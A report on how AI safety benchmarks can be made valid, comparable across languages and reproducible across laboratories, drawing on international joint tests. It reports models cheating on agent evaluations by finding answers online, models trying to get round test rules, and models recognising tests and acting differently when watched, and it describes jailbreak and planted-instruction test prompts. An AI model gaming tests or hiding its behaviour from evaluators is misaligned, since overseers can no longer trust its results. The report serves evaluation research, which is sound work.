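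For some risks, a valid metric should give worse safety scores as models become more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might reasonably get a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon. Evaluators should therefore say what correlation they expect between capability and safety scores, and why, before they treat a correlation as a fault in the metric.

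### How a valid metric decays

A metric can pass every check and stop working later, because models change and developers learn what the test rewards.

The most visible form of decay is saturation, when a test no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure it with an index from 0 to 1:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

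If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the top five models score between 95% and 96%, its saturation index is 0.89, which counts as high. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to use the square root of the number of questions, which treats 10,000 questions as 100, to stop huge benchmarks from dominating. With all 10,000, the index in the example would be practically zero. When they tried the full numbers on their 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same band. The index is therefore better for deciding which benchmark to replace first than for counting how many are worn out.

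A study of 60 benchmarks found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Saturation can be good news. If a valid test shows that every leading model refuses to help with a certain crime, a regulator can keep that test as a minimum requirement and use a harder one to compare models.

Contamination means that test items, or close copies, are in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems. Evaluators can detect this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and checking whether the score drops. Bean and colleagues report that scores dropped significantly when researchers did this for GSM8K. The American, British and Singaporean laboratories that reconciled their GSM8K results in 2024 may therefore have agreed on an inflated score. Akhtar and colleagues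 similarly cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, increasingly reflected whether a model's training data included the software projects behind the tasks.

AI agents can also exploit loopholes in a test without this showing in the score, so evaluators have to read the transcripts of what the agent did. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how NIST's CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts. On 40 tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, NIST counted three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. The three cases could have added at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score. Spot checks can easily miss cheating this rare, so NIST recommends using AI tools to help review more transcripts.

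Britain's AI Security Institute tested five more recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* describes how researchers at Berkeley got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving a single task. This shows that the scoring can be exploited, but doesn't measure how often models exploit it. Still, if a country copies a benchmark's code, its tests will have the same loopholes.

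### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The answers were scored with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

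This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour. There is some evidence that they do both. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, while removing that reasoning could make such actions more common. A test could therefore make a model look safer than it is. It could also make a model look less safe, because the model might misbehave if it thinks a simulation has no consequences. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount.

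One way to look for the problem is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The developers of the Beam model did this and found similar rates, except in their jailbreak test. They warn in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. For the same reason, that figure is a minimum for how often the model was aware of the test, and the true rate could be much higher.

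More realistic tests would help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet, so a model could reasonably guess that such a task is a test. Measuring awareness also has a validity problem. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in their scores came from which model had written the real-use transcripts, enough to change the ranking. So two laboratories with different collections of real conversations could disagree about which model is most aware.

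*The Evaluation Differential* proposes limiting the safety claim to what the evidence supports. For example, an institute could report that a model did not deceive anyone in a certain set of tests, and how often it showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Other countries would then know not to treat the result as a claim about everyday use.

### When every country makes the same mistake

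Suppose ten countries adopt BBQ accuracy as their measure of bias, use the same questions and settings, and get matching scores from their laboratories. A model that reasons well would look unbiased in all ten, whether or not it treats people fairly. Adding more laboratories would reduce the random error but not the systematic error.

A common metric can even make such a mistake harder to notice. If the ten countries used different bias benchmarks, contradictory results would give them a reason to investigate. With a single benchmark, they lose that warning, and every developer has the same target to train for. Countries could reduce the risk by having at least one laboratory run a different measure on the same models, but this would help only if the second measure didn't share the first one's flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other programs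 that also use arrests to stand for crimes, which would give a false sense of security.

Officials could reply that an imperfect common metric is better than none. Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every benchmark article they reviewed, so governments that insist on a flawless metric may never get one. Meanwhile, each company can choose the test on which its own model scores best. A shared public metric makes that harder, and many users may find its flaws sooner than a few would. Wallach and colleagues respond to a similar argument, that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They think evaluations that "kind of work" are no longer enough as people use AI systems in more real situations, and they want stronger evidence when the stakes are high.

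The case for using an imperfect metric is strong under three conditions. First, its error should affect all the systems being compared about equally. A test that is slightly too easy can still rank models correctly, unlike one that only some of the models saw in training. Second, governments should claim no more than the test measures. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, despite likely contamination, but call for greater clarity when people interpret it as a measure of logical reasoning. Third, someone needs the authority to revise or withdraw the metric, using criteria set in advance, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend. This may be difficult for governments, because amending an agreement can take longer than a benchmark stays useful.

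If these conditions don't hold, the metric can be worse than none. A high AgentHarm score might lead a regulator to approve an agent that tried to carry out the harmful tasks but failed, whereas without a score the regulator would have to examine the agent or restrict its use.

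## Making a test mean the same in every language and country

An error that affects every system equally may not spoil a comparison, but translation can introduce errors that affect one language more than another. A test has measurement equivalence if the same score means the same thing in different languages or countries. The scores can still differ. If a chatbot is less safe in Kiswahili than in English, an equivalent test would show that. Without equivalence, nobody can tell whether a gap in scores comes from the chatbot or from the test.

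*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses a formal definition by the psychologist William Meredith:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the true level of the construct, g is the group and F is the probability distribution of the score. The equation means that if the true level is known, also knowing the group does not help predict the score.

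### How psychologists check a translated questionnaire

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, explain the standard method with a survey about immigration in Germany and the United States. People rate how far they agree that their country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. Researchers then model each answer like this:

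answer = starting point + slope × attitude + error

The slope is how much the answer changes when the underlying attitude changes. Equivalence has three levels, each allowing more comparisons than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both countries | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which questions reflect the attitude | nothing yet |
| Metric | also the slopes | relationships, such as how much attitudes change with age |
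| Scalar | also the starting points | average attitudes |

Researchers first let the slopes and starting points differ between countries. They then require equal slopes, then equal starting points as well, and check after each step whether the model fits the data much worse. A common rule of thumb is that a fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, should not drop by more than about 0.01.

Suppose Germans and Americans have the same attitudes toward immigrants, but the German word for "welcome" in a survey question is warmer than the English one, so Germans hesitate to agree. Germany would look more hostile to immigrants on that question. Researchers could still compare older Germans with younger ones, because both groups read the same word.

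Exact equivalence often fails to hold when researchers compare many countries. Some newer methods allow small differences, while others identify groups of countries in which the questions work the same way. A metric might therefore be comparable within a region but not worldwide.

A correctly translated question can still mean different things in different countries. Surveys have long asked whether "most people" can be trusted, and *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* used data from 51 countries to find out whom respondents had in mind. In 41 countries they mainly meant people outside their own circle, but how wide a group they imagined varied considerably. Two countries could therefore show the same level of trust even though their respondents were thinking of different groups of people.

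Psychologists also check individual questions for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people with the same level of the construct answer an item differently depending on their group. In *An Assessment of the Measurement Equivalence of English and French Versions*, Delisle, Kwakkenbos and colleagues (2014) checked a depression questionnaire completed by 1,007 English-speaking and 248 French-speaking Canadian patients. One item asks about having "the blues", which makes no sense when translated literally into French, so the French version refers to a feeling of depression. French speakers scored lower on this item than English speakers who were equally depressed overall, perhaps because the French phrase is stronger.

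Two of the other 19 items also showed DIF, one in each direction. Correcting for all three changed the difference between the language groups by only 0.04 standard deviations, so researchers could safely combine the two versions.

When items in a translated test behave differently from the originals, the differences don't always cancel out in the total score. *Cross-cultural validation of the Turkish Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)* found 21 items that behaved differently in Turkish and Dutch. The differences probably cancelled out on the anxiety scale, but on the distress scale most of the affected items shifted scores in the same direction, making Turkish patients look more distressed than they were. Someone checking a translated test therefore has to look at both the individual items and the total score.

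*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that psychologists rarely check whether a test measures the same thing in different groups, and that tests often fail this check when someone runs it. AI evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that psychologists have solved this problem.

### Translated benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the same idea to AI. They gave about 100 models two translated benchmarks: MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and part of Global MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, in seven languages. Their simplest model estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item:

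probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

To find items with DIF, they compared each language with English in three steps.

1. They chose as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages.
2. They used the anchors to put both languages on the same scale, so that a language in which everything is harder wouldn't make every item look faulty.
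3. They tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English.

On average, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the tested MMLU items had shifted significantly. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%). The average shift across tested items was about 22 percentage points, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem in English might have a 28% or a 72% chance in another language.

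Model rankings were more consistent across languages than the difficulty of individual items. Dhar and colleagues chose half the items by their difficulty in one language and ranked models on those. The order was close to the full ranking in another language, with a typical correlation of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. A government could therefore have some confidence in which of two models is better at mathematics in Swahili, but should be careful about comparing a Swahili score with an English one.

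These results are for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The method would miss a shift that affected all the anchors equally. When an item is harder in Telugu, the cause may be a bad translation or a gap in the model's Telugu vocabulary. An evaluator would want to fix a bad translation but report a vocabulary gap, so someone who speaks Telugu still has to read the item.

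### A safety test in ten languages

Safety is harder to compare across languages than mathematics, where problems have right answers in every language. Governments tried to compare it in early 2025, in one strand of the Network's second joint test. Singapore led the work with institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Vij and colleagues describe how the group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

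The institutes started with 699 prompts from three existing datasets and produced over 6,000 new translations, using machines and people. Native speakers checked the translations, which covered only part of the set in some languages.

| Harm category | Prompts | An unacceptable answer would |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | follow an instruction to ignore earlier rules, for example by revealing a password |
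| Privacy | 148 | help to expose someone's private information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | help someone to plagiarise or get round copyright |
| Violent crime | 100 | encourage or enable violence |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | encourage or enable crimes such as tax evasion |

Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and a third model judged the answers. The institutes discussed the harm categories together, though Adan and colleagues note that Singapore built the tools that applied them. Human reviewers then decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The published rates use the reviewers' verdicts wherever these differed from the judging model's.

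On average across languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't identify which model had which score. Acceptability rates were generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English rate for both models.

The average gap between French and English was only about 1%, but the gaps on some types of prompts were much larger. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks. Japan's team found that jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

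Both models date from 2024, and the institutes based their results on a single run per language. The scores are therefore poor evidence about the models people use now, but the problems with the method could affect a test of any model.

One such problem was the judge. In six languages it disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time.

| Language | Disagreement | Example of what went wrong |
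|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | the judge missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers to one set of prompts |
| Telugu | 15.0% | it accepted a step-by-step plan for a deepfake advertisement because a short discussion of ethics followed |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | it accepted answers that leaked the first letter of a user's name |
| Farsi | 8.9% | it overlooked refusals unless they came at the start of an answer |
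| French | 8.3% | it accepted an answer that refused to reveal a password but quoted it |
| Korean | 6.7% | the scoring did not treat "4ever" as equivalent to "F0r3v3r" |

The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as enough.

A single disagreement rate can be hard to interpret. The French team reported that people and the judge agreed in 97% of cases on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed more often on what counted as a refusal. A regulator who cares only about harmful answers would find the judge much better in French than the 8.3% disagreement rate suggests.

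### What the judge missed in Japanese

The Japanese team published full counts for one set of 400 prompts, so readers can work out how the judge's mistakes changed the result.

| | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers found by people | 81 (20.25%) | 30 (7.5%) | 12.75 points |
| Unacceptable answers found by the judge | 41 (10.25%) | 11 (2.75%) | 7.5 points |
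| Share of unacceptable answers that the judge caught | 51% | 37% | |

The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its mistakes made the models look safer. It ranked the models correctly but understated the gap between them by about two-fifths. If the pass mark were 90% acceptable answers, the first model would fall well short by the human count (79.75%) but only one answer short by the judge's count (89.75%).

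The judge's mistakes on refusals were larger. People counted 152 refusals from the first model and 224 from the second, while the judge counted 67 and 150.

Evaluators could correct for this by having people check some answers and estimating what share of the bad ones the judge catches. But a correction worked out on one model may not fit another. Using the first model's catch rate, an evaluator would estimate that the second had given 22 unacceptable answers, when people found 30. The two catch rates might differ only by chance, since 30 is a small number, but that is also a reason not to rely on either. People would also have to check many accepted answers to find the judge's misses, since only about one in 20 of the answers it accepted from the second model was unacceptable to people.

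A judge's errors are more likely to distort comparisons between languages than comparisons between models. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 20% of prompts in both English and Japanese, and the judge catches 90% of them in English but only 50% in Japanese. The published rates would be 18% and 10%, and the model would look much safer in Japanese. In the psychologists' terms, the slopes differ, so the test isn't equivalent even if every prompt is perfectly translated.

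The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The Japanese reviewers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This may have made them more likely to agree with the judge, in which case the judge's true error rate would be higher than the measured one. The Japanese team recommended hiding that information in future.

One way to check a judge is to give it the same answer in several languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) sets the standard that a reliable judge should reach the same verdict each time. That is a useful minimum, but a judge would still pass if a warning at the start of an answer misled it in every language. The Network's third joint test added a second judge, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). This helps only if the two judges don't share a weakness.

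People who speak the language therefore still have to check the judge. Yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, found that most validation of LLM judges still uses only English. It recommends human checks especially for languages with little written material online, where a judge is likely to be weakest and qualified reviewers may be hardest to find.

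### What translation can't fix

Some prompts stop working even when the translation is good, such as the one about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but its reviewer judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. To fix this, the institutes would have had to choose a different poem or agree on whose law to apply.

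Refusals are also hard to compare across languages. Vij and colleagues report that models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem impolite. In Farsi, models often explained first and refused later, or just offered a legal alternative. When asked how to create malware, one model called it unethical in English, but in Farsi it gave general information about software development and never mentioned malware. The guidelines counted only outright refusals, so a tally of refusals could make the models look less safe in Farsi than they were.

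Some indirect answers are worse than direct ones, though. When a prompt suggested denying girls an education, the English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer disagreed only mildly and said that girls could benefit from education. Both counted as acceptable. A scoring rule that makes allowances for politeness could easily excuse answers like the Farsi one.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as harmful. One prompt asked how a rogue agent in a digital war had disabled copyright enforcement. The English and French answers were similar, but the French reviewer thought the detail was enough to act on and the English reviewer did not. Over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages, however, came from real differences in the answers rather than from reviewers' judgments. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another even though they shared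 a language, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Korean team suggested using several grades instead of a yes or no.

A model's weak language skills can look like safety, just as failed attempts at harmful tasks do on AgentHarm. Telugu answers were sometimes so garbled or irrelevant that reviewers marked them harmless. One French jailbreak failed only because the model decoded a question incorrectly and so never discussed the forbidden topic.

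It wasn't always clear which language the institutes were testing. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. Singapore's team suggested adding an instruction to reply in the language of the prompt. That would make scores easier to interpret but the test less like real use, because most users don't add such an instruction.

To keep translations uniform, the guidelines told translators to leave personal names unchanged, but this meant some prompts mixed languages or scripts. The mixture is especially awkward in Farsi, which runs from right to left. The Canadian team couldn't tell how much it had affected the answers.

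### Translated items, local items or both

Countries that want a common test can translate the same items or have each country write its own. With translated items, every country starts from the same questions, but a question written for one country may be odd or harmless in another. One privacy prompt, from a Japanese dataset, asks whether a named pupil at Bunkyo High School is Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of northern Japan. In Telugu, one model read the school's name as "Bank High School". The model refused to answer, but this was weak evidence that it would protect an Indian pupil's privacy.

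Indian writers might instead ask about a named pupil's caste, which would be a better test of the same construct in India. Local writers are also more likely to know the relevant slang, laws and prejudices. Singapore tried a version of this in a late 2024 challenge, in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. The challenge is described on the website that carries the report by Vij and colleagues.

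The drawback is that nobody can compare the scores directly. If a model gives acceptable answers to 90% of the Japanese prompts and 75% of the Indian ones, it may be less safe in India, or the Indian writers may have thought of harder prompts. A government could also write easy prompts so that its own companies' models score higher.

A mixed design combines shared measurements with country-specific ones. *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* describes one for health questionnaires in Britain, India, Russia and Zimbabwe. Of 40 questions, 30 behaved differently in at least two of the countries, including "How much do you value yourself?", which worked differently in Zimbabwe than in the other three. Removing all 30 would have left only 10, so the researchers instead compared the points on the scale where people switch from one answer to the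 next. They used the same value for countries where a point matched and separate values elsewhere. On physical health, 25 of Britain's 40 points matched those of at least one other country, but only seven matched in all four.

Governments could build a safety test along similar lines:

1. Agree on a written definition of the construct, such as helping someone to find out private facts about a named person.
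2. Collect common items from several countries, translate them, and check them for DIF on many models.
3. Have each country add items that fit the same definition, and let another country review them.
4. Have people check the judge separately in every language.
5. Publish the common and local scores separately. Countries would use the first for comparisons and the second for decisions at home.

The result would cost more than a translated test, mostly because of the reviewers. Several languages in the joint test had only one.

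*IndicSafe* (2026), a newer safety benchmark for South Asian languages, gives an idea of the effort involved. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted models' answers into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen reviewers, each fluent in English and at least one Indian language, then checked 3,000 answers, or 5% of the total. GPT-4o's agreement with the reviewers averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developers call this good agreement and think many of the disagreements were over borderline cases.

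The Japanese counts are a reason for caution about such figures. For the first model, they give a kappa of 0.62 for acceptable versus unacceptable answers, even though the judge missed half the unacceptable ones. *IndicSafe* uses four labels, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Its judge may have made quite different mistakes, but kappa alone isn't enough to tell. Developers could settle this by publishing, for each language, how many unsafe answers people found and how many of those the judge caught.

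## Running the same test in several laboratories

Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model even when they use the same language and questions. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run it. A government that relies on foreign test results needs reproducibility, which it can't infer from good repeatability because a laboratory with a software error may get the same wrong score every time.

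### How far apart two results can be

A laboratory's result can differ from the average of all laboratories for two reasons. Its own software and methods may push all its results in the same direction, and chance moves each run up or down. If the two effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

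Suppose that scores on a safety test have a standard deviation of 4 points between laboratories and 1.5 points within each one. The variances add up to 16 + 2.25 = 18.25, so the overall standard deviation is about 4.3 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two results is √2 times that of a single result. If the results follow a normal distribution, 95% of comparisons between two laboratories will therefore differ by no more than 1.96 × √2 × 4.3, or about 12 points. For two runs in the same laboratory, the equivalent limit is about 4 points.

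A regulator whose own laboratory gives a chatbot 84% would therefore have no reason to accuse a foreign laboratory of cheating if it reported 74%. The regulator also couldn't use the two scores to show that one chatbot is safer than another.

More runs would hardly help in this example, because they reduce only the smaller of the two variances.

| Change | Overall standard deviation | Gap between two laboratories in 95% of comparisons |
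|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 points | up to 12 points |
| Each laboratory averages ten runs | 4.0 points | up to 11 points |
| Laboratories align their methods and halve the variation between them, from 4 points to 2 | 2.5 points | up to 7 points |

### What can vary in an AI test

Laboratories that think they are running the same AI test can differ in many ways:

- **Model version and host.** Companies that host the same model may store its numbers with different precision or limit how much text it can handle.
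- **Prompts.** Testers choose how to word the instructions, how many worked examples to include and whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning.
- **Sampling settings.** The best known is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the host groups requests together.
- **Reasoning effort.** Many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer, and more usually improves the score.
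- **Tools.** An agent's score can depend on which software it can use and how long it may keep trying.
- **Judge.** Laboratories may use different judge models, instructions or human reviewers.
- **Number of runs.** A single run is more subject to chance than an average of ten.

Most of these choices stay the same each time a laboratory repeats its test. A laboratory can't discover their effect by running the test again, so it has to change them deliberately or compare its results with another laboratory's.

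### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial in late 2024, a rare case where laboratories published their scores side by side. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the trial's three benchmarks: the GSM8K mathematics problems, a reading test and a test in 14 languages. The teams met weekly and used two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect.

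On GSM8K, all three teams gave Llama-3.1 405B eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 94.8% in Britain's test, between its scores in the other two. Correcting the software differences that had lowered its score in Singapore's test cut the standard deviation across the three laboratories from 3.4 points to 0.9.

The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, yet at first their scores were the furthest apart. Sharing prompts was therefore not enough to make the scores agree. After the correction, their scores almost matched, while Britain's was still more than a point lower. Different examples might explain that gap, but the published results don't include a test of this.

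Three laboratories are also too few to measure reproducibility well. If their results follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.9 points is compatible with a true value of about 0.5 to 5.5 points. With ten laboratories, the range would be about 0.6 to 1.6.

The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the text doesn't answer, so a model can fail by making up an answer. This time the teams deliberately wrote different prompts.

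| Laboratory | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | none | basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | four | basic | 77.5 |
| United States | none | detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The margins are much smaller than the 9.4-point gap between the British and American scores, and they can't be used to predict what another laboratory would get with a different prompt. A government that saw only the British result could easily take "73.3 ± 0.4" to mean that the model's true score was almost certainly between 72 and 75.

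All three scores could be right. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt, so its score is better evidence of what the model can do with expert help. A basic prompt may be closer to what an ordinary user would type. If the test measured a dangerous ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, the highest score would matter most, and averaging the three would understate the risk. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggests reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies, which would show readers how much the strategy matters.

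Only the American team ran the multilingual test, so it provides no evidence about reproducibility. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

### Independent runs in the second test

The second joint test included an experiment on reproducibility. Japan repeated Singapore's main test in Japanese, and Australia repeated it in Mandarin. These laboratories used the same test settings but slightly different inference environments (the hardware and software that run the model) to find out how much the environment affects the results (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

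However, the report's main findings do not compare either run with Singapore's. The organisers also ran the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results "sufficiently consistent", but the main findings include no figures for this. Readers therefore can't work out how much the scores varied between laboratories or within one. A table of the repeated scores would have been more useful, especially since another government might require closer agreement between runs.

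### The third test: AI agents

The Network moved on to AI agents in its third joint test, in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity.

Singapore led the first strand and ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent could appear to send money or emails without doing any harm. There were three kinds of tasks:

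- A user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a planted instruction that the agent should ignore.
- A harmless request is unclear or carries a hidden risk, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password.

The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged about 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools that some tasks needed, so these figures don't measure safety alone.

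The small number of tasks makes each score imprecise. For a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) = 0.078

or about 8 points either way. This covers only the chance involved in choosing the tasks. Each result came from a single run, so the run-to-run variation is unknown. In Farsi, for example, the larger agent passed 47.4% of the tasks, compared with 57.1% in English. If the two sets of tasks had been unrelated, chance alone could have produced a gap of that size.

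The English and Korean tasks were translations of the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. Korea's team published the results for 239 pairs of English and Korean answers. Both answers passed in 62 pairs and both failed in 118. Only the English answer passed in 50 pairs, and only the Korean one in nine. The pass rate was 17 points higher in English, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the pairs are independent. Without the pairing, the margin would have been about 9 points. Laboratories that run the same items could compare their scores in the same way, but only if they share the result for each item.

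Teams can differ even in their arithmetic. For the larger agent's English pass rate, Canada's team reported 57.1%, France's 60% and Korea's 59.5%, possibly because they treated unclassifiable answers differently. A three-point gap is small here, but it could determine whether a product passes a test.

### When a judge gets the right total

Two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers checked their verdicts. One judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

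The overall pass rate can hide such errors. Japan's team published separate results for each kind of task. Combined with the number of tasks of each kind, its percentages give these counts for one agent in English:

| Task | Total | Passed by people | Passed by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with a planted instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that is unclear or risky | 25 | 17 | 17 |
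| All tasks | 156 | 88 | 88 |

People and the judge each passed 88 of the 156 tasks, or 56%. They must have disagreed on at least 30, because the judge passed 15 more of the harmful requests and 15 fewer of the tasks with planted instructions. If one laboratory had used people and another this judge, they would have reported the same score and might have concluded that their methods agreed. A different mix of tasks would have revealed the disagreement. The French team recommended examining the pass rate for each kind of task separately.

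The French team also found a weakness in the judge's instructions. The judge had to identify the type of task before grading the answer, although the testers already knew the type. The team wrote a version of the instructions without that step and tried it on a different model.

### Changing one setting at a time

Korea's institute tested the larger agent at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant differences in safety. It also compared models of different sizes and found that larger models usually passed more tasks, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud. Seah and colleagues suggest that the judge may have mislabelled some answers, or that the larger model carried out more of the harmful tasks because it was more capable. Since the institute relied on the two judges for these scores, a change in the judges' mistakes could look like a change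 in safety.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode. They made ten attempts at each task with standard settings, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, while higher temperatures reduced only one model's performance.

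These findings may not apply to other models or bigger changes. The agents that lost a tool usually found a simple workaround, such as starting Python from the command line when they could no longer call it directly. The model that still performed well at high temperatures had other settings that limited randomness. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1 but have tested under quite different conditions.

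Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. On Intercode, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other model did so for 57%, so a single run would not have reliably shown which tasks they could do.

Some failures had little to do with the models. One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. These problems may have lowered the agents' scores, although the agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways.

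Three laboratories ran this strand, but it doesn't measure reproducibility. The organisers' main statistical analysis estimated the effects of temperature, tools, prompts and text limits, but not the effect of the laboratory. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses a statistical model to divide the variation in scores into its sources, and demonstrates this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. If several laboratories shared their results for each item, a similar analysis could estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between laboratories.

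### A common procedure

Governments now have a written procedure to work from. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, for comment until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for independent testers that builds on the draft. This guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, though many of its practices also apply to agents.

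The table matches the main steps of the July document with the variation that each one can reduce or reveal.

| Step | What the laboratory does | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | states why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure, then picks a benchmark | laboratories measuring different things under the same name |
| Protocol | sets the items, prompts, model settings and scoring rules | prompts, sampling, reasoning effort and scoring |
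| Separate data | improves its prompts on one set of items and reports the score on another | prompts that suit only the items used for tuning |
| Repeated runs | tries each item several times and reports the uncertainty | chance differences within a laboratory |
| Judge check | compares the judge with people on a representative sample | the judge's mistakes |
| Recorded settings | notes the model version, host, code version, prompts and all other settings | hidden differences between laboratories |
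| Full logs | keeps everything that the model and the judge received and wrote | differences that the settings don't explain |
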